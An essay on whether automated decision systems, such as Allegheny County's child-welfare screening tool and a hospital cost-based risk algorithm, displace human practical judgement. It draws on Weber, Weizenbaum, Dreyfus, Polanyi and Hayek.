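# Practical judgement and automated decision-making: what is lost when procedure replaces it

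## What does it mean to replace practical judgement with procedure?

An automated decision system is software that decides a case or gives a person a score or recommendation for deciding it. Judges use such systems when setting bail, hospitals when choosing patients for extra care, welfare offices when checking claims, and firms when sorting job applicants. Supporters point to the systems' consistency and to decades of research in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did. Critics, many drawing on the sociologist Max Weber or on theories of tacit knowledge, reply that the software replaces practical judgement with calculable procedure. Some mean that the decisions get worse. Others mean that people lose a skill, or a habit of thinking together about cases, and would object even if the decisions got better.

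### A call to the hotline

In an invented case, a screener at a county child-protection hotline answers a call from a man who says that his former partner leaves her two children, aged four and nine, alone in the evenings, and that there is never any food in the apartment. The screener writes up the report, opens the county's records on everyone named in it and runs software, which returns a risk score of 16 on a scale from 1 to 20. The screener must then decide whether to send an investigator. A needless visit frightens a family and takes an investigator away from another one, but failing to visit when it is needed may leave a child in danger.

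The call is fictional, but the software has a real counterpart in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes a model that intake staff have used since August 2016 and that the county intends to "support, not replace, professional judgment". *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains how it works; Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build it. For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses county records about everyone in the report: earlier referrals, contact with the courts, the jail and other services, and details from the child's birth record. Race is not an input. The software turns each estimate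 into a rank and shows the screener only the highest rank among the children. The ranks run from 1 to 20, and each covers 5% of the predictions, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020).

Much of what the screener hears never reaches that model. The caller keeps coming back to a custody hearing next week. The file holds five earlier reports that he and the mother made about each other, all shortly before a hearing. The only serious conviction in the records is eleven years old and belongs to the older child's father, who has no contact with either child. These facts make a score of 16 look too high. Then the caller mentions that the mother's cousin has been sleeping on the sofa since last month, and goes quiet when the screener asks about him. The cousin is not in any record, so his presence cannot have raised the score, but he may be the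 only real reason to send somebody.

Staff at the Allegheny hotline notice things like these. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched screeners and supervisors at work and interviewed 13 of them. The researchers came across "retaliation reports" from feuding parents, a score that seemed high because the records included a jailed father who had no contact with the child, and a low-scoring report that staff sent for investigation because of a visiting relative. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) dismissed a ten-year-old prison term because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A decision-maker's private information consists of the facts that they can see and the software lacks.

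The score's advantage is that it weighs the facts in the records. Screeners could look up the same facts themselves, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, but the records run to hundreds of data elements. Before 2016 the county gave screeners little guidance on how to combine them and had no way to check whether anyone had read them. Screeners also never learned what became of the families, so a screener with a mistaken hunch about which histories matter could keep it for a whole career. Guessing the score's weights is hard even with practice. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that reports naming more people got higher scores. That is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but naming more children lowers the score.

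The screener and the model also assess different risks. The screener judges whether the children are safe this week, while the model estimates how likely a court is to remove one of them within two years, so a low level of worry and a high score can both be correct.

Practical judgement, Aristotle's *phronesis*, means seeing what matters in a particular case and what to do about it, including when a rule does not fit. The screener uses it to decide that the cousin matters more than the five reports. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. The screener may be sure that the caller's silence meant something but be unable to write a justification in the file. Joint attention is when two or more people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the others are doing so. The screener and a supervisor have it when they go through the dates of the reports together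 at one monitor, but not when they read the same file at separate desks.

### Informing, defaulting and deciding

When the Allegheny software gives a score of 16, the screener still makes the decision and may weigh the score heavily, lightly or not at all.

Suppose the score had been 19. If at least one child is 16 or younger, staff see a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number, and the referral goes to investigation unless a supervisor explicitly approves screening it out. The recommendation is now the default, though staff can still reject it and often do. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that they agreed with the default 61% of the time between December 2016 and November 2018, and De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end a year earlier, found 66%. But staff who reject it have to write out their reasons, and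 several told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to make too many overrides (decisions against the system's recommendation) because an analytics team reviewed the numbers every month. Some had sent cases to investigation against their own judgement for that reason.

If Allegheny removed the screener and sent an investigator whenever the score was 18 or more, the software would decide the case, and nobody would be in a position to ask about the cousin. Allegheny does not do this, but the screener's opinion already has no effect in some cases, because Pennsylvania law sends every report that meets the statutory definition of abuse to investigation. That rule involves no algorithm, and legislators were replacing judgement with procedure long before anyone had a risk model.

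One tool can combine two of these arrangements, which makes the evidence about it harder to interpret. Before the tool, the Allegheny hotline sent investigators to a larger share of reports about Black children than of reports about White children, a gap of about 11 percentage points. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed this gap by about 3 points, mostly among high-scoring reports, where the default usually applied. Findings about tools that only show a score may not apply to tools that set a default, let alone to software that decides alone.

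### Two meanings of "procedural rationality"

Writers use "procedural rationality" in two opposing senses. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". He contrasted this with substantive rationality, which depends only on whether an action suits given goals and constraints. For example, the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements has one right answer, and anyone who buys that diet is substantively rational, however they chose it. Simon's procedural rationality concerns how people find an answer, and it matters most where nobody can compute the best one, as in chess. A strong player seldom examines as many as a hundred branches of the immense tree of possible moves. The player recognises patterns from long experience and stops at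 a move that is good enough. Simon considered this trained recognition central to the player's procedural rationality.

Critics of automated decisions mean nearly the opposite. In their sense, people treat a decision as rational because it followed a specified procedure, whether or not anybody deliberated. American Affairs' *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy* traces the appeal of this view to an ideal of procedural fairness, which holds that rules should replace discretion wherever possible because people in power will abuse it. A screener who runs the software, gets the high-risk notice and assigns the case has done everything the protocol requires, so the decision counts as rational in the critics' sense. On Simon's account, whether it is rational depends on the thinking behind it, and a screener who stopped to consider the cousin has a better claim to have decided rationally.

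Some critics therefore cite Simon in support. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak builds on Simon's work to argue that AI often makes organisations less rational even as it improves their predictions, because good decisions also need sensitivity to context and a willingness to ask whether the objective is worth pursuing. Simon's views only partly support this argument. He thought people and computers shared much the same basic operations, such as storing and comparing symbols, and he described the search for efficient computation as a search for procedural rationality. If a screener cannot combine hundreds of records in the time available, handing that part of the work to software may well count as appropriate deliberation by his standard.

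It is clearer to use "procedural rationality" alone for the critics' sense and "Simon's procedural rationality" for his. "Substantive" also has two senses. Simon's substantive rationality is close to what others call instrumental rationality, the choice of effective means to given ends, whereas Weber used "substantive" for deciding by how well a result serves some value.

### Five claims inside the critique

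The critique bundles several things as well. Jemielniak starts from measurable targets that stand in for real goals and moves on to automation bias, which means following wrong automated advice or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. From there the argument runs through the loss of context to organisations that no longer question their own premises, with each problem feeding the others. Moser and colleagues (2021) fear that people who mistake "reckoning", or rule-driven calculation, for judgement will let reckoning take judgement's place. Arguments like these contain up to five claims:

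1. Judgement cannot be fully formalised, either as rules or as a trained model.
2. People defer to machines.
3. Their deference makes decisions worse.
4. The skill of judging decays.
5. People stop attending to cases together.

Better forecasts from the software would not refute the claim about formalisation, because somebody has to choose the question before the software can forecast an answer, and that choice is part of judgement. Philosophical argument about rules and cases does bear on the claim, as does the history of attempts to write the missing parts down. In 2018 Allegheny added the type of allegation to its model because screeners wanted it there. They can now pick "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict" from a list, but a category that broad leaves out the cousin on the sofa. An optimist would add an entry for visiting relatives, and a critic would reply that next week's case will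 depend on something else. Settling that dispute would not tell us how staff will behave, since a screener can ignore a model that captures everything relevant or follow one that captures very little.

Deference means adopting a recommendation in place of one's own assessment, whether or not the recommendation is right. High rates of agreement do not establish deference, since a screener and a model can reach the same answer independently. Better evidence comes from comparing similar cases with and without a recommendation, or from cases in which the recommendation is wrong. In Allegheny, a software fault produced some wrong recommendations by feeding incorrect inputs into the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 57% of the referrals wrongly flagged as high-risk, compared with 66% of all flagged referrals. This suggests that staff resisted the errors to some degree,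 but it is unclear how much of the 57% reflects deference, because many of those families may have ranked fairly high on a correct calculation too.

Even complete deference to a system's recommendations would do no harm if they were better than the decisions people would otherwise have made. To test for harm, researchers need data on outcomes, a comparison with what would have happened without the system, and some agreement on what a bad decision is. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that after the tool was introduced, error rates fell for both Black and White children, with fewer needless investigations at low and medium scores and fewer missed cases at high scores. This is evidence that a default can change decisions without making them worse. However, they count errors by whether the child was later removed from home, which is close to what the model predicts, so the result should not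 persuade a critic who thinks removal is the wrong measure.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Decisions can remain good while this happens, hiding the problem until the tool fails. Detecting it therefore requires testing people without the tool, ideally comparing those who trained with it and those who did not. The Allegheny staff who corrected for wrong scores had learned to make these decisions unaided, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether later recruits could do the same. When Kawakami and colleagues visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the software. It is also unclear how much skill the screeners had to lose, since they did not find out how their decisions turned out.

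Accuracy figures don't show whether people still discuss cases together. Finding that out requires watching offices at work, or running experiments that vary whether a group has the software. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), which considers algorithmic decisions alongside Hannah Arendt's political thought, gives a reason to value such discussions for their own sake: in them people meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide jointly. At the Allegheny hotline, the tool seems at first to have given staff something new to talk about. Screeners bet on what score a family would get, and a supervisor described colleagues puzzling over a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they later had such critical discussions less often, because replies to their objections tended to explain why the score was right after all. That decline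 has more to do with managers than with the software, and it could have happened even if the scores had been perfectly accurate.

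## What did Weber and his successors think calculation would drive out?

The worry that an accurate, well-run procedure might still deprive people of something is older than computers. Max Weber, who died in 1920, was less one-sided than many of the critics who now use his terms. He thought calculable procedure was spreading mainly because it worked better than what came before, and he saw that it protected people from officials' favouritism and whims.

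### Weber's two distinctions

Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (English translation 1947), classified actions by what guides the person acting. Some people act from habit or emotion. An instrumentally rational person weighs ends, means and side effects against one another, while a value-rational person acts on a conviction about duty, honour or loyalty, whatever the prospects of success. Suppose one screener at a child-protection hotline sends an investigator because a visit will probably do more good than harm. A colleague always sends somebody when a child has asked for help, because she believes adults owe children that much. She may plan the visit carefully, but she does not weigh the duty against its consequences. Weber was classifying this kind of action, not criticising it, when he wrote that absolute values are "always irrational" from the instrumental point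 of view, since the more devoted people are to one, the less they think about consequences.

Later critics usually use "instrumental rationality" to mean only the choice of means. Weber's concept also included weighing ends against each other, so it originally covered some of what these critics say it leaves out.

Weber's other distinction, between formal and substantive rationality, applies to whole systems. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can and do express its provision for needs in "numerical, calculable terms", most clearly by keeping accounts in money. Substantive rationality measures results against some ultimate value, and Weber warned that there are endless possible values, including equality but also a hierarchy of classes and success in war. Anyone who calls a procedure substantively irrational must therefore say by what standard, which critics fail to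 do when they treat substantive rationality as one good thing that calculation destroys.

Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality does not match his distinction between instrumentally rational and value-rational action. A clerk who follows a formally rational procedure purely out of devotion to duty is acting value-rationally. In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, Kalberg (1980) found four types of rationality in Weber's work, the practical and the theoretical as well as the formal and the substantive.

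### Officials who decide "without regard for persons"

Weber expected formal rationality to reach its fullest development in bureaucracy, where trained officials work from files and apply general rules "without regard for persons". He compared bureaucracy with machine production because it is faster, more precise and often cheaper than administration by part-time notables or committees. He thought it improved as officials shut out love, hatred and every other feeling that they cannot calculate. Calculation would therefore drive out the personal side of older forms of rule, in which a master acted from sympathy, favour or gratitude.

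Weber thought calculation would also drive out a way of judging. He used the name "Kadi-justice", after the judge in an Islamic court, for decisions that weigh the ethics of each case without deriving the answer from general rules. At the opposite extreme he pictured the judge as an automaton that takes in the files and the fee at the top and delivers the verdict, with its reasons, at the bottom. Jurists angrily rejected that picture, and he suggested this was perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come close to it. He also remarked that a bureaucracy can make it harder to handle a single case suitably, but he did not explain how.

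Weber thought calculable rules had usually replaced lords who granted favours as they pleased, and seldom wise officials who saw what mattered in each case. People who demanded equality before the law and guarantees against arbitrary treatment were therefore demanding formal rules, whether or not they liked bureaucrats. Weber also thought that modern officials must be able to give reasons that others can debate, even where they have wide discretion.

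Weber did not think everyone gained equally. People without property often want courts and administrators to make up for their disadvantages. That requires looking at who they are and how they live, which formal equality rules out. But informal justice does not necessarily favour the poor, because whether discretion helps a claimant depends a good deal on who exercises it. England's legal system was less formal than Germany's, and Weber thought its courts largely denied justice to the economically weak.

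Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, summarise an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that revives the case for rules. On this argument, people who value the rule of law should welcome "rule by automation" for the same reasons, because claimants no longer depend on an official's will when software decides routine cases. This seems right about hostile or corrupt officials, but it is less convincing about whoever writes the software's rules, since that person now has power over every claimant at once.

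Mökander and Schroeder distinguish two complaints about automated systems. The first is that some systems do not work as advertised, which audits and better engineering can help with. The second is that others work "too well" as instruments of calculation, treating people coldly and identically, as their designers intended. Better engineering does not address the second complaint and may make it worse.

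### The iron cage

Weber's most famous image, the "iron cage", comes from the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905). Weber wrote that the Puritans chose to treat work as a religious calling, but "we are forced to do so". Concern for worldly goods was supposed to lie on the believer's shoulders like a light cloak, but it had become an iron cage. In this passage, the cage is an economic order built on machine production. Critics of automated decisions extend the image to rules and offices, which is reasonable given what Weber says about bureaucracy elsewhere.

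The phrase "iron cage" comes from Weber's translator, Talcott Parsons. The German is closer to "a shell as hard as steel". A caged animal keeps its powers and could use them if released, whereas a creature that has grown inside a shell may be unable to live without it. Similarly, some critics of automated decisions say that procedure stops capable people from using their judgement, while others say that people who work under it never develop any.

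Weber wrote that new prophets might arise, old ideals might revive, or life might harden into mechanism. He did not predict which would happen, and broke off because he was straying into "judgments of value and of faith".

### From instrumental reason to Weizenbaum

Max Horkheimer, a leading figure of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, was much less reserved than Weber. He argued that reason had been reduced to an instrument, which people could use to work out how to get what they wanted but no longer to judge whether it was worth wanting. Weber had declined to rank ultimate values as a matter of scholarly discipline, and Horkheimer saw that kind of abstention as part of the problem.

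Jürgen Habermas, from the school's next generation, thought both men had treated one kind of reason as if it were the only kind. People also reason when they try to reach an understanding, by offering each other grounds they can accept or reject. Habermas feared that money and administrative power would take over parts of life that depend on this kind of talk, such as bringing up children. His argument provides a theoretical basis for the worry about joint attention. On his view, two colleagues who stop discussing a family because a score has settled the matter lose something even when the score is right.

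This line of thought reached computing through Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed that users believed it was intelligent. David Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024) lists Horkheimer among the thinkers whose influence Weizenbaum acknowledged in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech, a project of the Social Science Research Council, deciding is a computational activity that can in principle be programmed, while choosing is the product of judgement and draws on non-mathematical things like emotion.

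One of Weizenbaum's stories, recounted in University of St Andrews notes on the book, illustrates the distinction between deciding and choosing. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines. They were competent at finding a substitute means, but in Weizenbaum's terms they had decided something and avoided choosing.

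Weizenbaum did not deny that computers might reach correct verdicts in court or sound conclusions in psychiatry. He objected that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so showing that computers are accurate would not refute him. But he also wrote that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". This position is weaker, because someone who came to believe that a later machine was wise could accept the argument and still hand over the task. The objection lasts only if it concerns who ought to make a choice and answer for it, and he asserted this point more than he argued for it.

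### Judgement and reckoning

Recent critics in management studies apply Weber's terms to algorithms. Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond (2020) describe a future in which formal rationality has completely subordinated substantive rationality, and coin "calcucision" for the output of a calculation that people treat as a decision. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2021), try to explain how such a future could come about.

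Moser and colleagues begin with the pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, who held that people judging a situation work out which values are at stake as they examine it, so they form the standard and the judgement together. Reckoning, a term they borrow from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, requires values to be fixed beforehand as inputs and data to be taken as plain facts. A person can use calculations while judging, but a calculation cannot include this kind of judging. So when engineers try to combine the two, for example by translating ethical principles into design requirements, they have to change the ethics to fit the calculation. The people who commissioned the work believe that human values now control the software, and gradually come to accept its output as judgement. Moser and colleagues therefore think that efforts to build "responsible AI" may bring about the outcome they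 are supposed to prevent.

The argument about fixed inputs is serious. A hospital that decides in advance how much weight to give a patient's wish to stay at home does so before meeting a patient for whom that wish means something unexpected. But the last step is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence for it is thin. Moser and colleagues mention children who picked up a commanding tone from talking to digital assistants, and drivers in Marseille who followed out-of-date navigation into the harbour. The drivers trusted a machine too much, but it is hard to see how this shows a change in anyone's morality.

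Their pandemic example also counts both for and against their argument. In some countries, they say, governments kept questioning the data and weighing the social costs of restrictions, while in others the virus's reproduction number and hospital capacity determined the measures. But a government might decide, after careful judgement, to bind itself to such figures, perhaps because it expects lobbying for exceptions, a motive Weber would have recognised.

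### Does AI make organisations less rational?

Jemielniak gives the most detailed recent account of how calculation crowds out judgement inside organisations, and he describes four mechanisms. In proxy optimisation, software optimises a measurable stand-in for a goal like "hire the best candidates", and the gap between the two can widen while the measured results improve. Automation bias then makes the output hard to contest. Decontextualisation reduces each case to an instance of a category, as when an American welfare system rejects a homeless applicant who lacks the fixed address its form requires. Finally, in what he calls the suppression of reflexive judgement, precise answers discourage people from asking whether the target was right.

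An employee whose manager gives reasons for denying a promotion can dispute them. Jemielniak points out that a score of 73 out of 100 looks like a measurement, and people do not usually argue with measurements.

Przegalinska (2026) replies directly in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, accepting that all four problems are real but denying that together they establish his conclusion. He compares AI with organisations that are sensitive to context and willing to question their own goals, and she doubts that many such organisations exist. Long before they used AI, organisations responded to errors by adjusting their behaviour without changing their norms. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, NASA's routines kept people from recognising the danger. She also objects that he builds a general thesis from well-known failures. Every technology has failures, as do courts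 and expert panels, and we can learn from them what a better design needs. Formal systems sometimes even help people question a practice, by making patterns of decisions visible.

Przegalinska is right that "less rational" requires a comparison, and Jemielniak has no data on the same organisations deciding without AI. But Challenger is also a famous failure, so her evidence about human organisations has the same weakness she finds in his evidence about machines. Neither can say how often AI makes an organisation worse at questioning itself.

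They agree that an AI system deployed for a narrow task cannot assess whether the problem was framed correctly. This is true of a fixed risk score. General-purpose language models can now produce sensible objections to a target when asked, but people in the organisation may not ask for them.

### Separating prediction from judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are more hopeful. Their *Prediction Machines* (2018) treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. They use "judgement" to mean working out how much each possible outcome matters, which is much narrower than practical judgement. A decision needs both prediction and judgement, so cheaper predictions make judgement more valuable, much as cheaper coffee raises the demand for milk. If they are right, calculation leaves people with judgement in this sense, which was properly their part of the decision.

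A simple threshold rule shows how the division works. Let $p$ be the probability of harm if nobody acts, $H$ the cost of that harm and $c$ the cost of acting, and assume for now that acting prevents the harm completely. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pH$ and acting costs $c$, so it is better to act when

$$pH > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

Suppose the hotline's software estimates a 4% chance of serious harm to a child. A screener who considers that harm 20 times as bad as a needless visit has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%, and does not send an investigator. A colleague who considers it 50 times as bad has a threshold of 2% and sends one. They agree on the facts and the forecast. They disagree only about the ratio of $H$ to $c$, and no amount of data on past cases will settle that.

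The rule also exposes values that nobody has stated. An office that investigates every case above 10% is behaving as if a missed harm were ten times as bad as a needless visit. Once someone points this out, the public can argue about whether ten is the right number. Mökander and Schroeder see a similar benefit in a thought experiment where a government uses AI to find the tax policy that most reduces inequality. The government has to spell out what it wants in order to give the system an objective, and citizens can then debate that objective. But they also see a drawback, which is that a system that optimises for one stated end excludes the political values that compete with it.

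The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. If a visit prevents only half of the expected harm, the first screener's threshold doubles to 10%, so she also needs to know how well visits work, which a risk score does not measure. Someone must also define the harm before anyone can estimate $p$. The designers of Allegheny County's model defined it as court-ordered removal from the home.

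The values of $c$ and $H$ also change from case to case. A visit in the week before a custody hearing may do a family more damage than the same visit a month later, because one parent can use it against the other. Often only the screener knows about the hearing. The economists can allow for this by letting $c$ and $H$ vary, but then head office cannot set the values once and leave the rest to prediction. Somebody has to look at the family, and if Dewey is right, that person may not have a value for $H$ until they have looked.

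Some people decide by asking what kind of situation they are in and what someone in their role should do in it, rather than by comparing consequences. The organisation theorist James March called this the "logic of appropriateness", and *Making Choices Rational*, an article on how Simon's ideas shaped both organisation theory and AI, contrasts it with Simon's model of choice. The colleague who always responds when a child asks for help reasons in this way. The formula matches her decisions only if $H$ is infinite, and it then requires a visit at any forecast probability above zero.

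The separation is still worth making because it suits decisions with many similar cases and harms that people broadly agree on, and it helps locate mistakes even where no office could divide the work so neatly.

### When spending stood in for need

American health systems use commercial software that affects millions of people to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example, which gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the extra-care programme, and those between the 55th and 96th percentiles might enter it depending on what their doctors said.

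The procedure was sound by Weber's formal standard. It was numerical, it treated equal inputs equally, and by some measures it accurately predicted its target, the cost of a patient's future health care. Cost seemed a sensible target because sicker patients tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

Two patients may have the same heart disease and diabetes, but one sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost will rate the first as needing more help, even if its forecasts are perfect. Among real patients at the 97th percentile of the software's risk score, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing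 this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the economists' terms, the prediction was good but the judgement was bad. The bad judgement was the choice of cost as the prediction target, which probably looked like a technical matter because hospitals already record cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a reliable measure. An organisation that left prediction to its analysts and values to its managers could easily have had nobody checking the choice of target.

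The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. On one measure this removed more than 80% of the bias.

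Przegalinska reads the case as an argument for better proxies, and the repair supports her reading. But the new target, a count of each patient's conditions, is also a proxy, and it doesn't measure how much a patient suffers or whether the programme would help. Jemielniak can fairly add that someone had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and that the software would have kept ranking patients by cost until they did.

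*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the main study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The manufacturer's national data make it unlikely that the result was specific to that centre. These figures also don't show whether doctors choosing unaided would have found the sicker patients. The procedure's formality exposed the bias. Every patient had a score, so the researchers could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. If each doctor had picked patients on an unrecorded impression, the same bias could have existed but would have been much harder to measure.

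## Can judgement be written as rules or learned from data?

Critics who fear that calculation will replace judgement assume that judgement is more than calculation. For most of the twentieth century, defenders of that assumption usually argued that nobody could write judgement down as rules, and several philosophers and social scientists made a good case for this. Engineers have since largely stopped trying to write the rules and instead train software on examples, so that argument may no longer apply.

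### Cases that a rule does not fit

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that practical judgement requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. A cook who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do people less good than a cook who knows only that chicken is healthy. He adds that young people can be excellent at geometry but are seldom wise in practical matters, because they have not seen enough cases.

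Aristotle thought some matters were too varied for any general law to be right in every case. Builders on Lesbos measured irregular stones with a strip of lead that bent to fit each stone. He thought a judge should similarly adapt the law where it gives the wrong result, and decide as the legislator would have done had he known of the case.

Aristotle's argument assumes that the right decision depends on the details of a case, that a rule can cover only so many details, and that new cases raise relevant ones its author did not list. How often this happens varies by field, from never when someone calculates a parking fine from a table to constantly in child protection. Aristotle thought the law was right in most cases, and his argument gives us reason to expect exceptions but no way to estimate how many.

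Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) argues more generally that applying rules takes judgement that further rules cannot supply. Suppose a child-protection hotline's manual requires screeners to investigate neglect, and a screener must decide whether two children who are alone in the evenings are neglected. The manual might add that children under ten need adequate supervision, but then she has to decide whether a neighbour looking in at eight o'clock is adequate. Each new rule contains a term that somebody has to apply, so at some point she must apply one without a further rule. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot acquire from instructions. A doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in using them. He thought that working through examples sharpens the talent.

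Kant's regress argument is sound, and it shows that following rules depends on an ability that does not consist in consulting rules. Critics of automation also need to show that only people can have that ability, which the regress does not establish. Ordinary software needs no rule for following its instructions, because the hardware carries them out. But somebody has to sort cases into the software's categories first, as a screener does when she picks "Neglect" from a list, and that takes judgement. If a machine could learn to do this sorting, the regress would stop there too.

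### Knowing more than we can tell

Gilbert Ryle used a different regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that acting intelligently means first considering some truth about what to do and then acting on it. People can consider a truth well or badly. If considering it well required considering another truth first, nobody could ever get started. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that various things are true. A surgeon needs medical science, but someone could know a great deal of it and still operate badly.

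In the best-known reply, *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. In their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that some particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. You must also grasp that way practically, as someone who can use it does. They deny that people must consider a truth before they can act on it. Someone who opens a door knows that turning the knob will open it, and she uses this knowledge without thinking about it.

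If Stanley and Williamson are right, Ryle's regress argument fails, but that is little help in writing a rulebook. On their account, a cyclist's knowledge has the form "this is how to do it", where "this" refers to something she does, which a manual cannot contain. They and Ryle can agree that a beginner does not learn to ride by reading.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why skilled people cannot list everything they rely on. He thought people attend *from* clues *to* a whole that the clues make up. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) illustrates this with a portrait of the civil rights campaigner Ida B. Wells made from many small photographs. A viewer who sees Wells is using the photographs as clues. If she examines one closely, she sees another woman's face and loses sight of Wells. She can now describe the photograph, but not what it was contributing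 to the portrait. She is also relying on new clues, such as patches of colour, to see this second face. Every attempt to state the clues depends on others that remain unstated, so she can never finish the list.

A screener who is sure that a caller's silence meant something is in much the same position. If her supervisor asks why, she may mention how long the pause lasted, and the supervisor can fairly reply that callers often pause.

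Polanyi's account helps explain why interviews with experts produce incomplete rules. But it concerns only what a person can say about the clues she uses. Somebody with recordings of ten thousand calls and a record of what investigators later found might work out which pauses mattered without asking her.

### How a nurse becomes an expert

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how people outgrow rules as they learn. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restate their model as five stages, with a sixth stage of mastery for the highly motivated. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, illustrate the model with Patricia Benner's research on nurses from the 1980s.

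A novice nurse works through a checklist of signs anyone could recognise, such as a pulse above a stated threshold. As an advanced beginner, she starts to notice patterns she has met before. Once competent, she chooses a plan that determines which facts matter and which she can ignore, and she becomes emotionally involved in whether it works. A proficient nurse immediately sees what kind of situation she is in but still deliberates about what to do. An expert usually acts without deliberating. She notices a change in a patient's breathing, colour or mood and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything.

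The brothers used this model to criticise the "expert systems" of the 1980s, programs that engineers built from rules supplied by specialists. If the model is right, an expert who tries to state her rules will give the ones she learned as a novice, so a program built from them will perform like a very fast beginner.

Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who studies chess players, thinks the Dreyfus model leaves out too much of experts' deliberate thinking. *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012), his article, argues that chess expertise depends on combining intuition with deliberate search. In his account, as in Simon's, players recognise patterns that suggest promising moves, then look several moves ahead along a few of them. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called his criticisms "unfounded" and his reading selective, and Gobet (2018) replied. Defenders of the model point out that it describes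 experts as acting without deliberation only "when things are proceeding normally", and as stepping back to think in unfamiliar situations or when they want to improve.

This defence seems fair, but it concedes a good deal. Both sides now expect experts to deliberate when things are not proceeding normally, for example when a patient's symptoms do not fit together, and those are the cases where people most want an expert's judgement. Gobet's account also makes automation seem more feasible, since programmers can store patterns and run searches, and chess programs do both.

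In *From judgment to calculation*, Gill (2019) reports a related objection from Massimo Negrotti, that Dreyfus never explains what intuition is and that it could be the brain applying rules too fast to notice. Negrotti adds that an expert's personal rules must broadly agree with the ones she learned, or her decisions would fail. He is right that not noticing a rule is poor evidence that there isn't one, but a programmer can't use an unconscious rule until someone works out what it is.

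### Knowledge that stays where it is

Friedrich Hayek's argument is about where knowledge is held, and it would apply even if people could put everything they knew into words. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he described a shipper who earns a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper can say exactly which vessel has room, but by the time a planning office has collected that fact, the vessel has probably left. Official statistics also group together things whose differences matter locally. Hayek concluded that decisions should usually be made by people who know "the particular circumstances of time and place", and who can learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

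Faster communication weakens Hayek's argument but not Polanyi's. A ship's agent, for example, can now report spare space in seconds. Hayek's argument still holds where nobody reports a fact, or where nobody realises beforehand that it will matter.

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) uses the Greek word *metis* for the know-how that people build up through experience of a particular place or craft. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean still hands over to a local pilot to enter the harbour. Scott argued that formal organisations depend on *metis* that they cannot produce, and some of his best evidence comes from protests in which workers do exactly what the rules require. When Paris taxi drivers had a grievance, they sometimes obeyed every rule in the traffic code, which brought traffic to a stop.

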